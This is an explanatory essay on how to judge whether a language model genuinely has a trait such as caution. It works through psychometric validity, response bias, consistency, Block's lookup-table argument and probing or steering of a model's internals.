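# Criteria for Telling Real Traits from Surface Imitation in Language Models

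## What it means to say that a model has a trait

A large language model, the kind of program that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Users and researchers often describe these models with words for human character, such as cautious, agreeable, anxious, or sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them). In psychology, these words name traits, which are lasting tendencies of a person, as opposed to temporary states. Their meaning is less clear when applied to a model. A model that seems cautious may have genuine structure, meaning something stable in it that produces the cautious behaviour and supports predictions about new cases. Or its output may resemble caution without any such structure, which is surface imitation (often called mimicry in the literature).

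The difference matters in practice. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that psychological profiles of models now bear on safety assessments and on the use of models as stand-ins for human research participants. A safety tester who calls a model cautious usually means that it will also be cautious in untested situations.

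Suppose a tester asks a model to rate how well the statement "I am cautious" describes it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model answers 5. How much the tester can learn from that answer depends on how the model produced it and what the tester does next.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of books, articles and websites. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, writes this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), meaning that the probability of the token at position t, given all earlier tokens, is a function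 f of those tokens and the parameters θ. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

To generate text, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how much the outputs vary, and a program that always takes the most probable token gives the same text each time.

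A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know, so a model that predicts such stories well has to represent both. The paper uses "persona" for a character that a model learns to simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as the underlying characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. Likewise, an agent may act quickly when nothing is at stake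 and still be cautious.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Marks and colleagues think this stage selects and refines one of the many personas learned in pretraining, and that people who chat with an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that character. They distinguish the character from the network that generates it, as one would distinguish David from the story's author, and they are unsure how completely this view describes assistants.

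A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. It contains the user's question and often instructions from the application's developer. It can also assign a character ("You are a reckless stunt pilot"), and the model's answers then tend to follow that character even though no parameter has changed. A persona can therefore come from training and be present at the start of every conversation, or come from the prompt and depend on text that the next conversation may not contain.

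### How psychologists measure a trait

We can't see caution directly, so we infer it from behavior such as reading a contract twice. An attribute of this sort is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". If a person has the attribute, we can predict that they will probably do Y in situation X. Ye and colleagues use the word more modestly for models, to mean a systematic pattern in the responses, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. Genuine structure, as defined above, also requires that something in the model produce the pattern, but not that the model feel wary.

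Researchers usually measure traits with an inventory, a standard questionnaire whose item ratings add up to trait scores. Respondents rate each item on a scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such items, has a Deliberateness scale that is close to the running example. Four of its ten items are forward-keyed, so agreement counts towards the trait ("Choose my words with care"). The other six are reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against it ("Jump into things without thinking"), and the scorer turns a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2 before adding up the ratings.

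Reverse-keyed items are meant to detect response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option label, regardless of the item's content. A respondent who answers 5 to every item scores 26 out of 50 on Deliberateness, with 20 points from the four forward-keyed items and 6 from the six reverse-keyed ones. The same respondent scores 50 out of 50 on the IPIP's Playfulness scale, which has ten items, none of them reverse-keyed. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, measures Cautiousness with two reverse-keyed items, "Make rash decisions" and "Act without thinking", so this respondent gets the lowest possible score.

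Meyer and colleagues put the point into a simple equation. In words:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. If F is a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then the scale's midpoint plus (F − R)/2 estimates the trait, and (F + R)/2 minus the midpoint estimates the bias. On a five-point scale, a respondent who always answers 5 gets a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias estimate of 2, the largest possible. A respondent who answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed one gets a trait estimate of 5 and a bias estimate of 0. The same logic applies to behavioural tasks. If the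 risky choice is labelled "A" in some problems and "B" in others, a preference for risk and a preference for the letter "A" lead to different choices.

A good measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes three forms of reliability. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one scale, as when respondents who deny making rash decisions also deny rushing into things. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this, is 0.76 for the Deliberateness scale. Test-retest reliability is stability over time, as when a person scores about the same in March and in May. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between equivalent wordings, as when "I am cautious" and "I tend to be careful" get similar ratings. Reliability doesn't establish what a scale measures, because a strong habit of agreeing can also make its items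 correlate.

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, and treats each group as reflecting one underlying dimension. If people who report making rash decisions also report acting on a whim, but are no tidier or messier than anyone else, rashness and tidiness come out as separate factors. The best-known result in people is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. UBC Sauder's *NEO Personality Inventory-Revised (NEO PI-R)* describes a standard 240-item instrument. It divides each of the five into six narrower facets and places deliberation under conscientiousness.

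A score has construct validity if it measures what its label claims. The questionnaire item "I am cautious" has face validity because it appears to be about caution, but Lin considers face validity a shortcut and asks for accumulated evidence. Part of that evidence is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, a caution score should correlate with a preference for safe bets. The evidence also includes discriminant validity, which is separation from measures of different constructs, so the caution score should not simply track vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate both with a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). Its correlations with social class and vocational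 aim are negligible, which is evidence against the alternative that the test measures academic ambition.

Such a pattern of expected and unexpected correlations rests on what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of predicted relations among constructs and observations that gives a construct its meaning. For caution, the network might include the predictions that cautious respondents check before acting, that they check more often when mistakes are more serious, and that caution correlates negatively with impulsiveness but has little to do with sociability.

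Following a causal theory of validity, Lin adds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. This condition matters more for models than for people, and a questionnaire that meets it for humans does not necessarily meet it for a language model.

### Looking inside the network

Psychologists mostly have to infer a person's traits from outside, but when a model's parameters are available, researchers can inspect and alter its computation directly. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A direction is a vector of the same length that corresponds to a concept or trait. One common way to find a direction for caution is to subtract the average activations over many rash texts from the average over many cautious ones. *Story Imprinting* (2026)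 describes how researchers have extracted persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, including sycophancy and evil.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. To build one for caution, researchers train it on activations from texts they have labelled cautious or rash, then check whether it classifies new texts correctly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for example, applies probes for emotional content to both base and post-trained models. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information when it generates text.

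Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. Researchers add the direction while the model is writing and see how the text changes. If the direction controls caution, for example, adding it should make the model hedge more and take fewer gambles. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes vectors from copies of a model saved during training, adds them to later versions, and measures how much the expression of the trait changes from its unsteered level.

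### Four explanations for one answer

The model that gave "I am cautious" a 5 may tend to agree with any statement. If so, it would also have given "I make rash decisions" a 5, and the rating carries no information about caution.

A model that describes itself as careful may instead have recognized what the item is testing. Lin lists as a threat to validity that inventory items can appear word for word in models' training text, so that an answer reproduces a learned association. Even a new item can look enough like a personality test for a model to give the approved answer, and "careful" is usually approved. People do something similar. Cronbach and Meehl refer to studies that compare scores under the instruction "tell the truth" with scores under "make yourself look good to an employer".

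The answer could also come from a role the model adopted for this conversation. The prompt might have begun with "You are a meticulous accountant", or the user might have spent an hour describing investments that went wrong. The caution may then be thorough, extending to advice and word choice, and yet be absent from the next conversation.

Finally, the model may have a disposition that also governs its behaviour elsewhere. Whatever leads it to rate itself as cautious would then also lead it to ask before deleting a user's files or to decline to guess a drug dose, so an observer could use the rating to predict such behaviour.

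These explanations lead to different expectations if the tester goes on asking:

| Source of the 5 | "I make rash decisions" | Unfamiliar, indirect question about caution | "I am cautious" in a new conversation | Task with a risky shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing | Agrees | No prediction | Agrees | No prediction |
| Recognition of the item | Disagrees | No prediction | Agrees | No prediction |
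| Role for this conversation | Disagrees | Cautious answer | No prediction | Avoids the shortcut while the role lasts |
| Disposition | Disagrees | Cautious answer | Agrees | Avoids the shortcut |

A reverse-keyed item thus reveals the habit of agreeing but does not distinguish between recognition, role and disposition. The sources can also mix, since a model with a real disposition towards caution may still have a mild habit of agreeing that inflates its rating. The distinction between role and disposition is also less sharp than it appears in the table. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is itself a character, which post-training has made the default. Its caution and that of the prompted accountant would then be performances in the same sense, though they would differ in how long they last and how many situations they cover.

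### Three respondents

In a study of people, the respondent is the person who fills in the form. In a study of language models, it is whatever the score describes, which can be a model, a model under a persona prompt, or a single run.

A score for a model should describe what stays the same over many conversations, so it has to use repeated answers and, preferably, several wordings of the questions. A single run is one sample from the model's probabilities, and an answer of 5 might have been a 3 in another run. A score for a model under a persona prompt describes the model and the prompt together. *The Personality Trap* (2026), for instance, has models generate populations of personas and compares the personas' questionnaire scores with those of the source personalities.

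Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, show how to separate a model from its runs. Ten models rated a large vocabulary of words on qualities such as morality and emotional arousal, five times per word, and a statistical model split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + model-and-word + noise

The word term is the part of a rating that all models share, and the model term is one model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The combined term is how this model rates this particular word after the word and model terms are removed. Whatever changes from one repetition to the next is noise. The same scheme fits the running example, with items in place of words. A model may give "I am cautious" a 5 because nearly every model agrees with it, because this model rates everything high, because it rates this item unusually high, or because of noise. Only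 the combined term separates this model's answer from both other models' answers and its own response bias, and even that term may not reflect caution.

The meaning of a correlation also depends on what counts as a respondent, because reliability, factor analysis and convergent validity all depend on differences between respondents. A study that compares fifty models measures whether models differ in caution. If a researcher gives one model fifty persona prompts, the same statistics show whether it can play cautious and rash characters distinctly. If the researcher repeats one prompt fifty times, the differences reflect only random sampling. One study can therefore find that caution scores are consistent and valid, while another finds that they are unstable when the wording changes, without either being wrong. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports earlier findings that instructions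 can induce a trait which questionnaires then detect, and that scores shift with paraphrase, item order and conversation history.

### Five criteria

Researchers have proposed five criteria for telling genuine structure from surface imitation. Applied to caution, they run as follows.

1. Consistency across contexts: the model behaves cautiously in different conversations and kinds of task, wherever the situation gives a cautious agent reason to.
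2. Robustness to controlled changes in the prompt: the caution score stays the same under changes that have nothing to do with caution, such as the order of the answer options (invariance), and moves as predicted under changes that do, such as higher stakes (sensitivity).
3. Generalization to new items: the description holds for questions and situations that the model is unlikely to have met in training and that played no part in building the measure.
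4. A predicted pattern of correlations: the caution score agrees with other measures of caution, and separates from measures of other things, in the way that the nomological network lays down beforehand.
5. A causal role inside the model: when researchers change the internal structure that supposedly carries caution, cautious behaviour changes with it.

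## Arguments about which criteria are necessary

A model might behave cautiously in every test, while researchers who examine its activations find nothing that its cautious answers have in common. Such a model meets the first four criteria and fails the fifth. People who think caution is an inner cause will deny that the model is cautious, while people who think caution is a way of behaving will accept that it is. They agree about every observation, so their disagreement is about what "cautious" refers to, and the answer determines which criteria a model has to meet.

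### What a trait word refers to

Psychologists have long had the same disagreement about people. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) sorts their positions into realist, operationalist and network views. A realist takes caution to be something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that we know through its effects. An operationalist takes "caution" to mean only whatever the Deliberateness scale measures. On the operationalist view, it is easy to establish that a model is cautious, but the claim is nearly useless to a safety tester, because a high score would imply nothing about whether the model asks before deleting files.

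The network view comes from Cronbach and Meehl. They hold that a scientist makes clear what something is by setting out the laws in which it occurs. These laws can connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs. They may be merely statistical, but at least some laws in the network must involve observations. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory by entirely different procedures, but they call both "temperature" because both have the same place in the theory. By this reasoning, a questionnaire and a betting task can both measure caution. On this view, researchers with different networks mean different things by the same word. If one uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness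 may persuade the first that it does not.

Against this, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend a realist condition: the attribute must exist and must cause the scores. Lin applies this causal theory to language models. Borsboom and his colleagues think that earlier theorists paid too much attention to meaning and correlation, and that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

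Some accounts of belief and desire in the philosophy of mind have weaker criteria, which don't require any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, review these accounts to decide whether language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files for its memories, goals and plans, have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Because each definition refers to the other, an observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a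 rational agent who has them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of an agent in a simulated town whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Without the goal, little would connect these conversations. Traits connect behavior in the same way. On a dispositional account, a cautious agent would check, ask or hold back wherever a mistake would be serious by its own standards, so what it would do in situations that never arise counts as much as what it has done.

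Many philosophers require more than this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that a majority of philosophers of mind are representationalists, who think belief depends on what goes on inside the believer's head.

### How much consistency a trait needs

Hardly anyone would have a trait if traits required the same behaviour in every situation. People who are careful at work can be careless on a ski slope. Mischel (1968), in *Personality and Assessment*, reviewed studies of behaviour across situations and found that the correlations were seldom much above 0.30.

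Epstein (1979), in *The Stability of Behavior*, replied that a single act is a poor measure, much as a single questionnaire item is. When he averaged over more and more events, stability rose to high levels, whether the data were self-ratings, ratings by others or objective behaviour. A standard formula from test theory explains the effect. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then the averages of two separate sets of k situations correlate at

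k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If behavior in single situations correlates at r = 0.25, average behavior across sets of five situations correlates at 0.63, and across sets of twenty at 0.87, because averaging reduces the effects peculiar to each situation and keeps what the situations share. A tester who sees a model act cautiously in one task and rashly in the next therefore learns little about whether the model has the trait.

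Averaging a model's behavior across situations keeps anything the situations share, including a preference for the letter "A", and discards the pattern of how the behavior varies between them. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) treats that pattern as part of personality. Someone who is consistently careful with money and reckless on skis is predictable in both respects. Similarly, two models might have the same average caution, one because it is careful with medical questions and the other because it is careful with financial ones. A hospital choosing between them would want to know which was which.

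High consistency can even be evidence against a trait. Cronbach and Meehl say that whether stability supports an interpretation depends on the theory of the construct. They would distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. Similarly, a model that hedges as much about a sandwich filling as about a drug dose is consistent, but it is not responding to risk. The criterion in the list above therefore covers only situations that give a cautious agent reason for caution. This qualification is sensible, but it lets a defender of the trait excuse any rash act by saying that the situation gave no reason for caution. The defender can prevent this only by listing the relevant situations before the test.

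*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) takes six criteria for a personality trait from personality psychology. A trait must be an internal factor, be consistent, remain stable over time, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and describe it well. The paper concludes that language models fully satisfy none of these criteria. Part of its evidence against consistency is that models change their questionnaire answers when a prompt assigns them a personality. But human actors can also do this on request, and we don't conclude that they have no personality of their own. The finding doesn't show what a model tends to do without such a prompt.

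Their requirement that individuals differ is also stronger than a tester needs. If every model flattered its users equally, flattery would not distinguish them, but every model would still flatter. But Zierahn and colleagues are asking whether models have an equivalent of human personality, and they allow that models may have other kinds of stable characteristics, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

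### Robustness and the actor

Nearly every account includes invariance. If a caution score changes when the answer options are reordered, it partly measures their order. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence includes a similar requirement, that sentences with the same meaning give the same result, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". They treat all four conditions as matters of degree and point out that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. A few failures under rewording therefore show how imprecise the measure is but are not enough to refute the attribution.

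Sensitivity requires the score to change when the construct does. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on Harold Gulliksen, argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores, the rise is evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, and evidence against the test if it doesn't. A researcher can apply the same reasoning to a model by instructing it to take more care. If its questionnaire score rises and it also handles files more carefully, the questionnaire is tracking something about its behavior, but if only the score rises, the instruction has just changed how the model answers the questionnaire.

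A good actor can satisfy both halves of the criterion. Suppose an actor plays a meticulous accountant for a week without a break. She rechecks every sum, answers forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items as the accountant would, handles questions she has never heard before, and grows more careful as the amounts increase. On Friday night she drives home much too fast. An observer who had seen only her flawless performance would have wrongly expected her to drive carefully.

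Cronbach and Meehl say that if a temporary influence can change scores over a wide range, a result is only limited evidence of a person's typical behaviour. Testers of language models can remove such an influence in a way that an observer of people cannot, by deleting the prompt and starting a new conversation. If a model's caution then disappears, it belonged to the model under that prompt.

The remedy works less well if post-training has made a character the default, as Marks and colleagues suggest, because the performance is then already under way when any ordinary conversation begins. A dispositionalist can reply that a role which never ends and governs all behaviour is a trait. Anyone who wants to separate the role from the performer has to name a circumstance in which the performer would depart from the role, such as a prompt that removes the dialogue format, or find a difference inside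 the network. The actor's case is therefore a strong objection to inferring a lasting trait from one conversation, but a weaker one to inferring it from behaviour as a whole.

### New items and the lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block offered a more radical objection to behavioural tests in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, say an hour, and store the list in a machine. Each time a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but the machine only searches the list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour.

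If the programmers had chosen a cautious reply at every point, the machine would appear cautious. It would agree with "I am cautious", disagree with "I make rash decisions", stay cautious when questions were reworded, and become more hesitant as the stakes rose. No conversation within the hour would show that it was working from a list, because the list contains every such conversation. Yet most people would say that any caution belongs to the programmers.

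One reply is that nobody could build a machine that looks up whole conversations. Even if a conversation had only two sensible continuations at each step, a hundred steps would produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible conversations, far more than the 10¹² parameters of a trillion-parameter model. A model that responds sensibly to arbitrary new questions must therefore use a more compact method. This makes a pure lookup table an unlikely explanation of a model's caution, but the caution could still come from a mixture of memorized answers and shallow rules, including one as short as "say that you are careful when a questionnaire asks."

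Interpretationists can respond differently. A simple version of their view would credit thermometers with beliefs. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett avoids this by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. Someone who knew how Block's machine worked could explain every reply by pointing to the programmers' list, and so might not call the machine cautious. But an interpretationist who adds this condition takes some account of how the system works, which Block argued matters.

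The criterion of generalization, as stated in the first section, requires testing a model on questions it is unlikely to have met in training. No such question exists for Block's machine, so it cannot pass. But a tester could not discover this from its replies, because whether a question is new to a system depends on the system's history. To apply the criterion, a tester needs access to the training data or a good reason to think that a question is too recent or too unusual to appear in it.

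Herrmann and Levinstein describe what can happen when researchers neglect the criterion. An earlier group had trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original statements. A probe for caution might likewise detect long sentences or the word "perhaps".

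A model that fails on new items may still have a real trait. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, and who interprets intelligence as skill with words. A block-arranging test with mimed instructions then turns out to depend strongly on the same factor. The researcher still has a construct but has to reinterpret it. Similarly, a model that is careful only with medical questions has a narrow form of caution, and a tester who still calls it "cautious" without qualification makes a false prediction about how it will handle other questions.

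### Correlations across traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked how to tell whether two measures agree because they measure the same trait or because they work in the same way. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose that researchers measure caution and sociability in a large number of models, once by questionnaire and once by behavioural task. The correlations might look like either column of this invented example:

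| Correlation between | Measures follow the traits | Measures follow the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Caution questionnaire and caution task | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sociability questionnaire and sociability task | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Caution questionnaire and sociability questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Caution task and sociability task | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Caution questionnaire and sociability task | 0.05 | 0.05 |
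| Sociability questionnaire and caution task | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly and substantially. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, and also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in a similar way across methods. The first column of numbers satisfies these requirements. In the second column, the questionnaires alone would show strong and orderly correlations, but these would come from the form of the test, for instance from a habit of agreeing. *Validity and the Research Process*, a textbook that follows Campbell and colleagues, treats convergence among several operations as the main way to gain confidence in a finding.

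The more the methods differ, the more useful the comparison is. Two questionnaires with similar wording can agree because they share a flaw. Even a questionnaire and a written account of a risky decision are both texts that the language model has to continue, and it may recognize both as tests of caution. A task in which the model handles files differs more from a questionnaire, and a measurement of the model's activations differs even more.

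Cronbach and Meehl also give more weight to successful predictions about many unlike things than to predictions about similar behaviours, since no rival explanation is likely to cover them all. Their example is a scale from a long psychiatric questionnaire, which developers built from the answers of patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on the scale, as did professional actors, and high scores predicted dropping out of school. An underlying attribute might explain all these results, whereas no description of a single kind of behaviour covers both shooting accidents and acting careers. This is the best argument for speaking of traits instead of listing behaviours.

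Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity is 0.60², or 36 per cent. That share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. A caution score could likewise reflect caution only in part.

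Borsboom objects that psychology rarely has the kind of networks this argument needs. He says it usually has "nomological sketchwork", a collection of loosely connected and loosely defined notions that fits too many interpretations. Research practice partly supports his objection. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

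Even a precise network would still fit more than one attribute. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth, what most Westerners believe, and what is true and easy to verify all satisfy the consistency conditions that some researchers have used to find beliefs. In the case of caution, a model that tries to avoid harm and one that tries to avoid blame might produce almost the same correlations, and would differ only when a harmful act carried no blame.

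### A cause inside the model

Researchers can test the causal condition far more directly on language models than on people. They can't increase a person's extraversion by a fixed amount and repeat the questionnaire, but they can do something close to this with a model by steering its activations along a chosen direction. Cronbach and Meehl already counted interventions as evidence. They cite Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was therefore a better measure of planning.

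Herrmann and Levinstein call their version of the condition "use", which requires the model to rely on a representation when it produces text. In their example, a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then chooses the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that representation as a belief.

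Grammar is easier to test than belief. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because the effect depends on the believer's aims. An honest agent and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. Caution is hard to test for a similar reason, since a more cautious model might ask more questions, refuse more requests or quietly check its work twice. A researcher who accepts any of these as the expected result after seeing it has tested very little.

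Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation. They look inside models for the practical reason that behavioural evidence about models is scarce, while researchers have unusually good access to their internals. At the time, they described models as systems that do not plan far ahead and cannot do much to the world. Behavioural evidence is less scarce for language agents. The party planner in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example acts over days and leaves a long record of choices that an interpreter can examine. Access to internals is still a reason to look inside wherever researchers can open the model.

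Interpretationists do not require a trait to have a single inner cause, but they still have reason to care about causes. Suppose two models both ask before deleting files, one because it weighs the consequences of mistakes and the other because the word "delete" triggers a stock question. They behave alike until a task involves a command with a different name that erases a disk, and the second model runs it without asking. The difference in mechanism is therefore also a difference in disposition, and an experiment on the internals may reveal it before any damage is done. It is only in cases like Block's, where by stipulation no untested conversation remains, that causes matter in a way no behaviour could show. Ordinary disputes about models are seldom like this, so the two camps will usually want the same experiments but disagree about whether a broad enough behavioural test could replace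 them.

The first part of the condition, that the attribute exists, is harder to meet for some traits than for others. Lin gives the example of a model that agrees with "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established these for current models. Lin recommends using computational analogs, constructs that play the same theoretical role as the human trait but may work through a different mechanism. More of the human concept carries over for caution than for anxiety, because the role of caution is largely to shape what an agent does when mistakes have serious consequences.

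Finding the internal cause of a behaviour does not settle whether the behaviour reflects a real trait. An actor playing an accountant all week is careful because she intends to play the part, and changing that intention would change her behaviour. Similarly, a persona prompt could activate a direction in the model that produces caution for as long as the prompt remains. A direction may also control only how cautious the text sounds, so that steering along it adds "perhaps" to every sentence without changing the model's choices. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a real trait must correspond to one such direction or could depend on several in different situations.

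### Networks as a middle ground

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the network view is the best available compromise for capabilities such as reasoning. He thinks the causal view demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. The main alternative to both views is the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which researchers ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben finds too little guidance in this account, which on his reading leaves open what the construct is.

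He recommends four steps. Researchers first write down the network. For reasoning, they might use one from human psychology, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. They then build a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, for each narrow task in the network. Next they combine the benchmarks into capability scores and check whether the correlations across many models match the network. Finally they resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks or the network. He adds that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, while anyone can run another benchmark on the same models.

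The proposal has clear merits for traits. People who hear a model called cautious may expect everything that goes with caution in humans, and building a network requires whoever makes the claim to write those expectations down so that they can be tested against data. But trait research lacks some of the conditions that Freiesleben relies on. Checking correlations across models requires models that differ, and Zierahn and colleagues report that most studies find similar profiles in all models, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. If fifty models are almost equally agreeable, agreeableness will correlate with hardly anything else, however well researchers measure it.

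Freiesleben also claims that coherence with the network is at least necessary, since any causal structure would produce systematic correlations. But coherence is necessary only if the models differ in the trait and nothing masks the differences. Causes can cancel each other out, and Cronbach and Meehl themselves describe two tests of one construct that should correlate only weakly, because a second attribute raises one score and lowers the other. A trait that all models share to the same degree would produce no correlations across models.

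Human networks are also a problem because models learn from text in which people describe which traits go together. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern in its answers by drawing on what careful people tend to say about themselves. Matching the pattern is then weak evidence of a trait, unless the network also predicts things that the text does not spell out, such as how a model will treat an unfamiliar tool. Freiesleben defends the human network as a starting point that keeps words close to their everyday meaning, and expects that researchers may have to revise it. Some researchers instead derive trait dimensions from models' own behaviour, which a later section covers.

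When data and network conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. This is reasonable while benchmarks are poor, but a researcher who blames every failed prediction about a trait on the questionnaire will never give up the trait. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl hold that anyone who changes the network after a failure has in effect redefined the construct and has to gather fresh data before relying on it again.

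Freiesleben concedes that coherence does not meet the causal standard, quoting Borsboom and colleagues' remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". But he says a good fit still partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology, even if no causal structure exists. The network is therefore a middle ground on when people may use psychological terms, but not on what is inside the model, because Block's machine and the actor could both satisfy a network of purely behavioural measures. A network can help distinguish them from a lasting disposition only if it includes predictions about internal changes and about what happens when the role ends. Nothing in Cronbach and Meehl's account prevents researchers from adding such predictions.

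The table sets out the five criteria with these arguments in view, again using caution as the example.

| Criterion | Who requires it | Can behaviour alone establish it? | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across contexts | Zierahn and colleagues, as one mark of personality; dispositionalists, as a pattern that may vary with the situation; Cronbach and Meehl, where the theory of the trait predicts it | Yes, for the kinds of situation that testers sample | Whether a response bias or a constant role produces the pattern |
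| Robustness to controlled changes in the prompt | Herrmann and Levinstein, as coherence under rewording; Cronbach and Meehl, where the network predicts it | Yes | Whether the caution outlasts the prompt or the conversation |
| Generalization to new items | Herrmann and Levinstein, as uniformity across subjects; dispositionalists and interpretationists, within the range that the trait word covers | Only with knowledge of what the model met in training | How the model produces its answers, and how it behaves outside the range tested |
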